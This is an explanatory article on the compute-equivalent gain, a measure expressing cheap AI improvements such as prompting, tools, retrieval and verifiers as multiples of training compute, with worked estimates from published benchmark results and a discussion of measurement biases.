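# Measuring cheap AI innovations as multiples of training compute

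## What a compute-equivalent gain is

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures how much an innovation improves an AI model as a multiple of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. If a new way of prompting a model has a gain of 5, it helps as much as training the model with five times the compute would have. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in a survey of cheap techniques for improving existing language models. The same kind of multiple can also measure changes to training itself, such as a new architecture or cleaner data.

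### Training compute

A language model contains a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and training sets them so that the model predicts text well. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and estimate the total with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

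*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, or four, bringing the total to six. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, such as the computation that grows with the length of the text in view. It also assumes a single pass through the data, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes, so anyone who trains on the same text twice has to count the tokens twice.

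Davidson and colleagues, for example, calculate the training compute of OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters. It was trained for 140,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, or 280 billion tokens in all. Six times 66 billion times 280 billion is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The compute used to train OPT-66B could have trained a smaller model on more text. A model is compute-optimal when its developers split compute between model size and data in the way that gives the best performance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) takes about 20 tokens per parameter as optimal, following the "Chinchilla" scaling laws of 2022. At that ratio, OPT-66B's training compute would have suited a model of roughly 30 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. OPT-66B was trained on only about four tokens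 per parameter. A gain measured against such badly proportioned models can come out too high or too low.

Most of this compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied body of text. Post-training is what developers do afterwards, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Davidson and colleagues use "post-training enhancement" more broadly, for any technique that developers apply after pre-training, including some that involve no training.

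### Loss, accuracy and the logarithm of compute

Researchers commonly measure the effect of this compute in two ways. The first is cross-entropy loss. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is high when it gave the actual token a low probability. Researchers average the loss over text that the model has not seen. The second is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers.

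Kaplan and colleagues found that, when model size and data grow suitably, loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a reduction of a little over 3 per cent. Each tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by about 11 per cent. Multiplying compute by the same factor therefore brings roughly the same improvement each time, which is what people mean when they say that performance rises with the logarithm of compute. The pattern can't continue forever, because no amount of training removes the unpredictability of natural text itself. Later formulas add a constant for this, which *Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes as the irreducible loss.

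Benchmark accuracy is less tidy. It starts at the level of guessing and cannot pass 100 per cent, so its curve against the logarithm of compute tends to have an S shape: flat at first, then steep, then flat again. In the steep middle part, each doubling of compute adds a fairly similar number of points. Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models and tested them on twelve benchmarks, and found that for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters a short formula describes the curve well:

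−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy (rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero), C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. When Krajewski and colleagues used smaller runs to predict the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute, the average error was about 2 percentage points. An older approach, described in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Krajewski and colleagues argue that the errors of these two steps compound.

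Others are less confident that accuracy is predictable. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a standard curve of accuracy against compute missed the largest model's score by a median of 21 points. At least part of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of benchmark used. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, whereas *Hinted Scaling Laws* also covers tests on which the small models score close to zero, so their scores show very little of how accuracy rises with compute. A compute-equivalent gain is subject to the same uncertainty, because calculating it requires knowing how performance changes with compute.

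### Why points on different tests do not compare

If one technique adds ten points on a mathematics test and another adds ten points on a test of general knowledge, they may not be equally good, because a point on one test may be much harder to gain than a point on the other. Some results are not measured in points. Davidson and colleagues ask how a 10 per cent reduction in perplexity, a measure derived from loss, compares with ten points of accuracy.

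The same difficulty arises within a single test. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observe that raising accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent is a much greater achievement than raising it from 89 to 94 per cent, though both are gains of five points. The first gain reduces errors by a factor of about 500, the second by a factor of about 1.8.

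Training compute works as a common unit because more of it improves performance on a very wide range of tasks. For any test where more compute helps, one can find how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement as the innovation.

### The definition in four steps

Davidson and colleagues calculate the gain as follows:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute C, without the innovation.
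2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute C, with the innovation.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach *p\** without the innovation.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

In each case the training should be compute-optimal, so that C and C′ are the smallest amounts of compute that reach those levels. Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary measurements, but step 3 usually requires some inference because often nobody has trained a plain model of exactly the right size. The next section describes ways to make that inference.

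In their toy example, an enhanced model performs as well as a plain model with five times the training compute. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a plain model trained with C = 10²³ FLOP scores 40 per cent on a mathematics test, and the score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. This relation between compute and performance without the innovation is the baseline curve. Now suppose a better prompt raises the score to 54 per cent. The 14-point improvement is 0.7 of the 20 points gained from a tenfold increase, so the plain model would need 10^0.7 times as much compute, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, to match it. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 5.

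We can now express the two ten-point improvements in the same unit. On the mathematics test, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points, so a ten-point improvement is equivalent to a gain of about 3.2, the square root of 10. If the knowledge test rises by only 10 points for every tenfold increase, the same improvement there is equivalent to a gain of 10. The gain for a given number of points grows as the baseline curve flattens, so a modest improvement can produce an enormous gain on a test where extra compute barely helps. If no plain model could ever do the task, C′ does not exist and the ratio is undefined. Davidson and colleagues give this as their reason for offering no estimate for many programs that turn a language model into an agent, such as one that plays Minecraft.

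They also point out that the gain could equally be defined as the compute the innovation saves while performance stays at *p*. The two definitions give the same number if the innovation is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. Otherwise they differ, so a reader comparing two published figures needs to know which definition each author used.

### Effective compute

Multiplying the gain by the compute actually spent gives what researchers call effective compute:

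effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × actual training compute

In the toy example, a developer who uses 10²³ FLOP has 5 × 10²³ FLOP of effective compute. If the developer then trains with ten times as much actual compute and the gain stays at 5, effective compute is 50 times the original 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, pictures an innovation as moving the baseline curve to the left, which reduces the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor.

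Whether the gain stays the same as compute grows depends on how the innovation changes the curve. Under the simple power law for loss, with its exponent of 0.05, an innovation that lowers loss by 1 per cent at every scale has a constant gain of about 1.22, because multiplying compute by 1.22 also lowers loss by about 1 per cent. An innovation that changes the exponent makes the curve steeper, and its gain grows with compute. *Fast and Simplex* cites studies in which most proposed techniques did not change the exponent. Instead of a single number, the exceptions require a CEG function, which gives the gain for each amount of training compute.

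Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is an awkward case for a different reason. Epoch AI notes that it lets developers reach existing capabilities with much less compute but does not let them surpass the best model already trained. The small model's effective compute may look very large, but applying distillation at the largest scale would not multiply effective compute there.

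### Where the measure came from

Researchers were holding performance fixed and comparing compute before the term "compute-equivalent gain" existed. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, used AlexNet as their baseline, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet had reached 79.1 per cent "top-5" accuracy on the ImageNet test, meaning that the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of images. They took later classifiers, mostly from public code, and counted how many passes through the training data each one needed to first match that accuracy. They then calculated the compute each had used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in a pass and the number of passes. By 2019 the best classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had.

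This is the saving version of the measure, which counts how much less compute is needed to reach an old level of performance. Hernandez and Brown thought that it understated progress, because it leaves out whatever made a capability possible in the first place. They suggested using scaling laws to estimate how far one would have had to scale up older models to match newer ones, which is very close to what C′ does. They also defined effective compute along these lines, by imagining that the models of 2012 were given more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", until they matched the models of 2018. Compute for the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over those years and efficiency on the AlexNet task 25-fold, so they estimated a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of the paper speculative, with good reason,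 because the 25 comes from image classification, while the 300,000 comes from the largest runs in any field, including game-playing systems.

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) also used compute as a yardstick, but they started from a different problem. They studied models that learn by trial and error, where the natural score is the total reward in a game. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, a player earns one point per enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. It takes some skill to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20, so the score rises unevenly during training. Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the minimum compute needed to reach that score with a model of any size in the same family, which made the uneven learning curves regular.

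Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. Measured against the family of plain models, the plain model has an intrinsic performance of C and the enhanced model has one of C′. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio C′/C. Every gain is therefore relative to a family of models, and a different baseline may give a different number for the same innovation.

### Which innovations count, and what "low cost" means

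Davidson and colleagues sort post-training enhancements into five groups, which sometimes overlap:

- **Tools:** teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine or a web browser.
- **Prompting:** changing the text that goes into the model, for instance by adding solved examples.
- **Scaffolding:** writing a program around the model that structures its steps and passes information between copies of it.
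- **Solution choice:** generating several answers and picking one.
- **Data:** producing more or better examples for fine-tuning.

Compute-equivalent gains can also be measured for changes to the main training run, such as a new architecture, better filtering of the training text, or a better split between model size and data. These changes are compared with an older training method, called the reference algorithm.

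"Low cost" here means using a small fraction of the compute that the original training took. By the rule of six, the fine-tuning that produced Toolformer, a model that can use several tools, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 × 10²² FLOP used to train the original model. A new prompt needs no training. Epoch AI's short summary of the survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reports that the one-time compute was below 10 per cent of pre-training compute in every case and often below 0.1 per cent. These figures exclude the researchers' labour and any extra compute used each time the model runs, which can be considerable.

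The measure has attracted interest in AI governance partly because the enhancements it measures are cheap. Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, but many more people can improve a finished model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses rules that apply to models above a certain amount of training compute, and suggests that regulators could add a safety buffer, in "equivalent pre-training compute", for future enhancements.

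Such a buffer would need to be set with care, because a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not mean the model has improved overall as much as it would with five times the training compute. More pre-training tends to improve performance on most tasks, while many enhancements improve it on only one. A model that has learned to use a calculator will do better at arithmetic, perhaps much better, but no better at translating a letter. A regulator who based the buffer on the gain from an arithmetic test would overestimate the model's general improvement. Relying on the average gain could lead to the opposite error, because a model with a small average gain may have improved a great deal in one narrow and dangerous field, such as chemical synthesis.

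## Turning a benchmark improvement into a multiple of compute

There are three ways to estimate C′, the training compute at which a plain model would match the enhanced one. The choice depends mostly on how many models someone has tested.

| Procedure | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | One enhanced model, and a larger plain model that scores lower | A minimum for the gain |
| Straight line | One enhanced model, and plain models of several sizes | A single estimate |
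| Two fitted curves | Models of several sizes, both with and without the innovation | The gain at each amount of compute |

Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers rather than running experiments, so their figures are either bounds or estimates based on very few models.

### A bound from two models

If a small model with the innovation outscores a larger model without it, a plain model would need more compute than the larger model had to match the small model's score. The gain must therefore exceed the larger model's training compute divided by the small model's. This argument assumes only that plain models do not get worse with more compute, so it doesn't require any particular baseline curve.

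Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) provide an example in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They wrote GSM8K, a benchmark of 8,500 school mathematics problems, and used it to test versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. As a baseline, they fine-tuned each model on about 7,500 of the problems and had it answer each test problem once.

For the enhanced version, they fine-tuned the model more briefly and had it write 100 solutions to every training problem. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On the test, the fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier chose one.

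With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI trained all the GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 1.20 × 10²² FLOP for the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and 3.14 × 10²³ for the largest:

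gain > (3.14 × 10²³) / (1.20 × 10²²) ≈ 26

Cobbe and colleagues themselves compare the boost to a 30-fold increase in model size. The difference probably comes from rounding, since 175 divided by 6 is 29 and 175 divided by 6.7 is 26.

Because the smaller system did only slightly better, the gain is probably not far above 26. This gain is relative to fine-tuning on the same problems, not to GPT-3 without fine-tuning. It depends on having enough of those problems, because verification brought no benefit with small training sets.

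A bound can never exceed the range of models tested. There was no larger GPT-3 to compare against, so even a verifier that solved every problem would have given a bound of "more than 26".

### A straight line through the plain models

With plain models of different sizes, one can estimate the baseline curve and read C′ from it. The simplest assumption is that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

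p = a + b · log₁₀(C)

Here b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. The enhanced model's score p\* lies on the same line at C′, so p\* = a + b · log₁₀(C′). Subtracting one equation from the other leaves the improvement, Δp = b · log₁₀(C′/C), and therefore:

gain = C′/C = 10^(Δp/b)

Davidson and colleagues apply this to a later improvement in verifiers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training them. Outcome supervision gives the verifier one label for the whole solution, as before, while process supervision labels each step, which shows where a solution went wrong. The paper compared the two methods on MATH, a benchmark of harder problems at middle- and high-school level, using both GPT-4 and models pre-trained with roughly 200 times less compute.

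With outcome supervision, the small system solved about 52 per cent of the problems and the large one about 72 per cent, so 200 times more compute bought 20 points. Process supervision raised the small system's score by about 8 points. Under the straight-line assumption, those 8 points are worth 8/20 of the 200-fold increase, measured in logarithms:

gain = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The calculation is easy to check, but it uses little data. The method in Davidson and colleagues' appendix calls for plain models at three or more scales, and here there are only two. A line can always be drawn through two points, so the data could not have shown that the assumption was wrong.

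The 20 points may not come from compute alone, either. The large outcome-supervised verifier was trained on automatic checks of final answers. The best small one was trained on labels from the large process-supervised verifier, and Lightman and colleagues found these labels noticeably more effective. With the same kind of labels at both scales, the extra compute would probably have added more than 20 points. If it had added 25, the 8-point improvement would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 5.4, and if it had added 15, by 17.

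### How a flat baseline produces an enormous gain

The straight-line method can be off by much more than this. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built Minerva by further training Google's PaLM models on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, cleaned so that the formulas stayed intact. They also tried majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times (256 times for the small model on MATH) and submits its most common answer.

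| Model | Training compute of the PaLM model (FLOP) | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 3.74 × 10²² | 1.5% |
| PaLM 62B | 2.90 × 10²³ | 4.4% |
| PaLM 540B | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 8.8% |
| Minerva 8B | 3.74 × 10²² | 14.1% |
| Minerva 8B with majority voting | 3.74 × 10²² | 25.4% |

Minerva 8B outscores PaLM 540B, which used about 67 times as much training compute as PaLM 8B. Minerva's improvement over PaLM 8B is therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 67. Adding majority voting nearly doubles Minerva 8B's score, but the lower bound stays at 67 because there is no larger PaLM model to compare it with.

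A straight line through the three PaLM scores rises by only 4.0 points for each tenfold increase in compute. It reaches 14.1 per cent at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1,600 times the compute of PaLM 8B, and 25.4 per cent at about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 1.1 million times the compute of PaLM 8B. Davidson and colleagues report nearly the same multiples from their own fit, 1,700 and 1.2 million, and comment that some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

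The gain is 10^(Δp/b), so halving the slope b squares the gain. A gain of 8 would become 64, and a gain of 1,600 would become 2.6 million. As the slope approaches zero, the gain for even a one-point improvement grows without limit.

Minerva's extra training also raised the 8B model's score on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, from 22.0 to 35.6 per cent. That is 13.6 points, slightly more than the 12.6 points it added on MATH. But the PaLM models improve by about 20 points per tenfold increase in compute on MMLU-STEM, so the gain there is 10^(13.6/20), or about 5, compared with 1,700 on MATH. Most of the difference comes from how little PaLM's score on MATH rose with compute.

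The larger figures also depend on the line continuing far beyond the data. It reaches 14.1 per cent at 24 times the compute of PaLM 540B, and 25.4 per cent at 16,000 times. There are already signs that the line is wrong, because the score rises by 3.3 points per tenfold increase in compute between the two smaller PaLM models and by 4.7 between the two larger ones. This is consistent with the foot of an S-shaped curve, where a straight line underestimates how fast larger plain models will improve and so overestimates C′.

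The comparison is much more reliable on GSM8K, where PaLM's scores rise steeply. Minerva 62B scored 52.4 per cent, and PaLM 540B scored 56.5 per cent with about nine times the compute. Since the enhanced model scored lower, its gain must be less than the compute ratio of about 9. The straight-line estimate of 5 is consistent with that limit.

### Whether better curves make the conversion safer

The formula that Krajewski and colleagues proposed in 2025, −log Q = A / C^α, is an obvious candidate to replace the straight line, because it bends and cannot pass 100 per cent. Fitting it to the same three PaLM scores produces very different gains:

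| Method | Minerva 8B | Minerva 8B with majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | more than 67 | more than 67 |
| Straight line, all three PaLM models | 1,600 | 1,100,000 |
| Straight line, two largest PaLM models | 920 | 240,000 |
| Krajewski and colleagues' formula | 330 | 5,200 |

For majority voting, the choice of curve changes the estimated gain by a factor of about 200. The lowest estimates are also unreliable, because two of the three PaLM models fall below the 5-point floor that Krajewski and colleagues set for their fits, and the ratio of tokens to parameters, which their formula holds fixed, varies widely across the PaLM models. The only safe conclusion about Minerva on MATH is that its gain was above 67, relative to the PaLM models as Google trained them.

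The newer work does help when benchmark scores rise steeply with compute. Krajewski and colleagues' average error was about 2 points for models a few times beyond those they had fitted. On a benchmark where a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, an error of that size changes the gain by a factor of only 1.3. Where a tenfold increase adds 4 points, as on MATH, it changes the gain by a factor of 3.2.

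A 21-point error, the median in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, would change the gain by a factor of 11 even on the steeper benchmark, and some of its tests resemble MATH, where the smaller PaLM models score close to zero. So the conversion has become safer for steep benchmarks and for values of C′ a few times the compute of the largest plain model tested, but not for hard benchmarks that plain models have barely begun to solve.

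### Curves with and without the innovation

Both methods so far measure the innovation at one model size. A researcher who can train models of several sizes, with and without the innovation, can fit a curve to each set and measure the horizontal distance between the two curves.

This is easiest with loss, which tends to follow a power law above the irreducible loss E. If the plain models follow L = E + A₁/C^α₁ and the enhanced models follow L = E + A₂/C^α₂, then C′ is the compute at which the plain curve reaches the enhanced model's loss. Setting the two losses equal and solving for C′/C yields:

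gain = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) · C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

The gain depends on compute, C, unless the two exponents are equal. It grows with C when the enhanced curve is steeper (α₂ larger than α₁).

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted curves of this kind to small models with up to 29 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for each type of model. They then took the lowest loss each type reached at each amount of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest.

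One of their comparisons was between a modern Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and a version with four components restored to their older forms. The exponents were almost the same, 0.093 and 0.089, and from the fitted curves they estimated the modern version's gain at 1.33.

Even this method is less precise than it looks. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead of the fits, they got a gain of 2.7. Recalculating it from the published coefficients, with exponents rounded to three decimal places, gives a gain of about 1.0, or no improvement. Because the exponents are small (1/α is about 11), a 1 per cent error in the reducible part of the loss becomes an error of about 11 per cent in compute. A paper that reports a gain from fitted curves should therefore include the unrounded fits, or preferably the losses themselves.

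### The CEG function, and two definitions of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues found that Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as an older architecture at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, so they describe the gain with a CEG function instead of a single number.

A toy case shows how this works and why the two definitions of the gain can give different results. Let x = log₁₀(C/10²²), which is 0 at 10²² FLOP and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose plain models score 40 + 10x on a test and enhanced models score 45 + 15x.

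| Training compute (FLOP) | Plain score | Enhanced score | Extra compute for the plain model to catch up | Compute the enhanced model saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 40 | 45 | 3.2× | 2.2× |
| 10²³ | 50 | 60 | 10× | 4.6× |
| 10²⁴ | 60 | 75 | 32× | 10× |

At 10²⁴ FLOP (x = 2), the enhanced model scores 75. The plain model reaches 75 when 40 + 10x = 75, at x = 3.5. That is an increase of 1.5 in x, so the plain model needs 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much compute. The saving is the reduction in compute needed to match the plain model's score of 60 at 10²⁴ FLOP. The enhanced model reaches 60 when 45 + 15x = 60, at x = 1, so it needs only a tenth of the compute.

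Both figures are horizontal distances between the same two lines, one at a score of 75 and the other at 60. The lines spread apart as scores rise, so the distance is greater at 75. The general formulas in this example are 10^(0.5 + 0.5x) for the catch-up factor and 10^((1 + x)/3) for the saving.

Davidson and colleagues define the gain as the catch-up factor and would report 32 at 10²⁴ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues define it as the saving, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. They would report 10 for the same innovation at the same scale. Both numbers are correct, but a reader comparing them would think they described two innovations, one three times as good as the other.

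It is better to report the catch-up factor as the compute-equivalent gain, because effective compute is the compute spent multiplied by that factor. A developer who spends 10²⁴ FLOP on the enhanced method gets a model as good as one trained without the enhancement on 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying by the saving of 10 would understate this as 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers should also state the compute at which they measured the gain, since the gain here is 32 at 10²⁴ FLOP but only 3.2 at 10²² FLOP.

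The saving instead measures how much less compute someone would now need to reproduce an existing capability. It is often easier to measure, because the plain model already exists and the matching enhanced model is smaller. It is also worth reporting, as "compute saved".

### Measurement faults and the direction of their bias

**Models from different families.** If the enhanced model and the plain model differ in architecture or training data, the measured gain includes the effect of those differences. This inflates the gain if the enhanced model comes from a better family and reduces it if the plain model does. Davidson and colleagues count two such cases among their 13 estimates. In one of them, they also had to guess the compute used to train ChatGPT, and chose a ratio of about 10 from a range of 4 to 24.

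Model families can also have very different slopes on the same test. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuned GPT-3 models that solving 80 per cent of GSM8K would take 10¹⁶ parameters, which implies a gain of about 9.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The PaLM models, which answered from a prompt with worked examples, gained about 29 points per tenfold increase. A ten-point improvement is therefore worth a factor of 11 on the GPT-3 line and 2.2 on the PaLM line.

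**Using models that are not compute-optimal** usually inflates the gain, because the largest models of 2020 to 2022 were trained on too little data for their size. Google trained all three PaLM models on 780 billion tokens, more than 90 tokens per parameter for the smallest but only 1.4 for the largest. The largest model therefore scores lower than its compute would allow, which makes the baseline too flat. If instead the large plain model is compute-optimal and the small one was trained on far more text than is optimal, the gain is underestimated.

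Bounds have the same problem. GPT-3 175B was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and that model might well have beaten the small model with a verifier. So the bound of "more than 26" is firm for GPT-3 but not for compute-optimal models in general.

**Saturated benchmarks.** At the bottom of a test's range, a line fitted to the plain models is too flat, which makes the gain look too large, as with PaLM on MATH. Near the top, the bias depends on the method. An enhanced model with a perfect score may be better than the test can show, so a bound based on that score may be far too low. A straight line fitted to the steep middle of the curve also underestimates the gain, because it ignores how much harder the last few points are for plain models. A curve that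 flattens near the top can overestimate the gain, because a point or two of noise there can produce a large multiple.

A baseline can even slope downwards. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from asking a model to reason step by step on Aqua, a set of algebra questions, using models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. Without step-by-step reasoning, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, so b was negative and the formula gave a gain of 0.05. That would mean the technique did as much harm as a twentyfold cut in compute, but it had raised the score, and they rightly call the estimate meaningless.

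When a paper allows several comparisons on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally keep the highest gain. If the gain is the same at every scale, the highest bound is the most informative. If the gain varies, the highest bound comes from the scale at which the innovation did best and is too high for the others. Authors' choices of benchmarks and baselines can add to this upward bias.

**Tasks that no plain model can do.** These tasks have no meaningful curve of score against training compute, which any finite estimate of the gain would need. A straight line through scores of 0 and 1 per cent will still produce a multiple, usually a huge one. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent programs instead. The baseline would be a simple scaffold that can at least attempt the task, and the gain would be how much more training compute the model inside it would need to match a better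 scaffold.

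## Estimates for prompting, tools, scaffolds and answer selection

The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues is still the broadest set of published gains for these techniques. Its figures are dated because they describe models released between 2020 and 2023, most of which were not trained to follow instructions. In the table below, one-time compute is the compute for fine-tuning as a share of pre-training compute, and running compute is the compute for each answer as a multiple of what the plain model uses.

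| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | about 2 on two tasks, more than 26 on SuperGLUE | none | 5× to 50× |
| Chain of thought (PaLM models) | about 9 on GSM8K, more than 67 on letter concatenation, less elsewhere | none | up to 10× |
| Chain of thought (later models) | 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks | none | up to 10× |
| Toolformer | 1 (no gain) to more than 20 | 0.1% | 1× |
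| WebGPT | about 13 | 0.01% | 1× |
| WebGPT with best-of-n | more than 220 on TruthfulQA | about 0.02% | grows with n |
| Retrieval | 1 to 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1× |
| LATS | more than 10 on HumanEval, about 400 on HotpotQA | none | about 80× on HumanEval |

### Prompting

A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the question, and the model continues the pattern. OpenAI tested this on GPT-3 in 2020. On two tasks, one about everyday physics and one about conversations, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with a few examples outscored the 13-billion-parameter model with one example or none. That gives a gain of about 2. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the smaller model with one example outscored the 175-billion-parameter model with none, so the gain exceeds 26.

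Part of that larger gain probably comes from showing the model the answer format. A model trained only to continue web text has no indication that a test requires a one-word answer, and a single example provides it. The examples require no training, but the model has to process them again with every question.

Chain-of-thought prompting adds worked steps to the examples in a prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a well-known illustration in which Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three. An ordinary example gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought example first works out that two cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given an example with steps, the model also writes out its steps on the next question. Each step becomes part of the model's input, so it can build on intermediate results instead of producing the answer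 at once.

Hand-written examples later proved unnecessary for improving scores. Adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" raises scores on many benchmarks, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, though often by less than examples written for the task do.

The high figures for chain of thought come from Google's PaLM models. On GSM8K, the prompt raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score by more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did, a gain equivalent to about 9 times the training compute. On letter concatenation, which requires joining letters taken from several words, the prompt added more than scaling from 8 to 540 billion parameters, so the gain is more than 67 times. That lower bound falls to 9 times on questions that went beyond the pattern of the examples.

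The largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, so Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain using models with 52 and 175 billion parameters that Anthropic had tested in 2023. Across seven benchmarks, the gain ranged from 1.2-fold on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to 2-fold on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They again fitted a line through only two model sizes, but all seven gains are smaller than the 3.4-fold difference between the two models, so the estimates don't require extrapolating beyond the data. These are therefore the most trustworthy chain-of-thought figures in the survey, at least for questions that involve little mathematics.

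In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined results from more than 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that chain-of-thought prompting had strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, accuracy was almost the same with and without written reasoning, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. The gain of 9 on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, therefore doesn't represent the technique's effect in general.

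### Tools and retrieval

Toolformer was trained to insert requests to tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a calendar, into its own text and to continue from the result. It builds on GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters. It outscored GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. It also outscored OPT-66B, which took 7 times as much, on question answering. It showed no significant improvement on translation, although it could call a translation system. GPT-J, GPT-3 and OPT come from different developers and were trained on different text, so some of the 20-fold gain may come from GPT-J itself.

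WebGPT is GPT-3 with a web browser. OpenAI collected about 6,200 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The gain of 13 measures the value of extra fine-tuning data rather than browsing, because all the models compared had the browser. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved the model more than increasing its size from 13 to 175 billion parameters did.

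The higher WebGPT figure does include the browser. OpenAI also added best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a second model, trained on human preferences, picks one. On TruthfulQA, the browser and best-of-n sampling together improved a 760-million-parameter model more than scaling it up to 175 billion parameters, which took about 220 times as much training compute. But TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and a larger plain model may repeat these as readily as a small one. If so, the baseline curve is almost flat, which would explain the large multiple, as it does for Minerva on MATH.

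Retrieval systems store short passages of text in a database. As the model writes, the system finds the passages most similar to the current text, and the model uses them to predict what comes next. In 2021, DeepMind added such a system to finished models by fine-tuning them on 3 per cent of their original training data. On text from Wikipedia, a model with 172 million parameters then predicted better than a model with 7.5 billion parameters and no retrieval, a gain of 43. On general web text the gains were 8 and 17 for two model sizes, and on two other datasets there was almost no gain.

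More recently, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from retrieval directly in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They pre-trained five models with different amounts of compute, tested them on MMLU and fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores. They then let the models retrieve passages from the datasets they were pre-trained on, and calculated how much compute a model without retrieval would need to reach the new scores. The last column of the table is recalculated from their published curve.

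| Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU, plain | MMLU with retrieval | Published multiple | Multiple with both scores read from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 1.90 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 7.04 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
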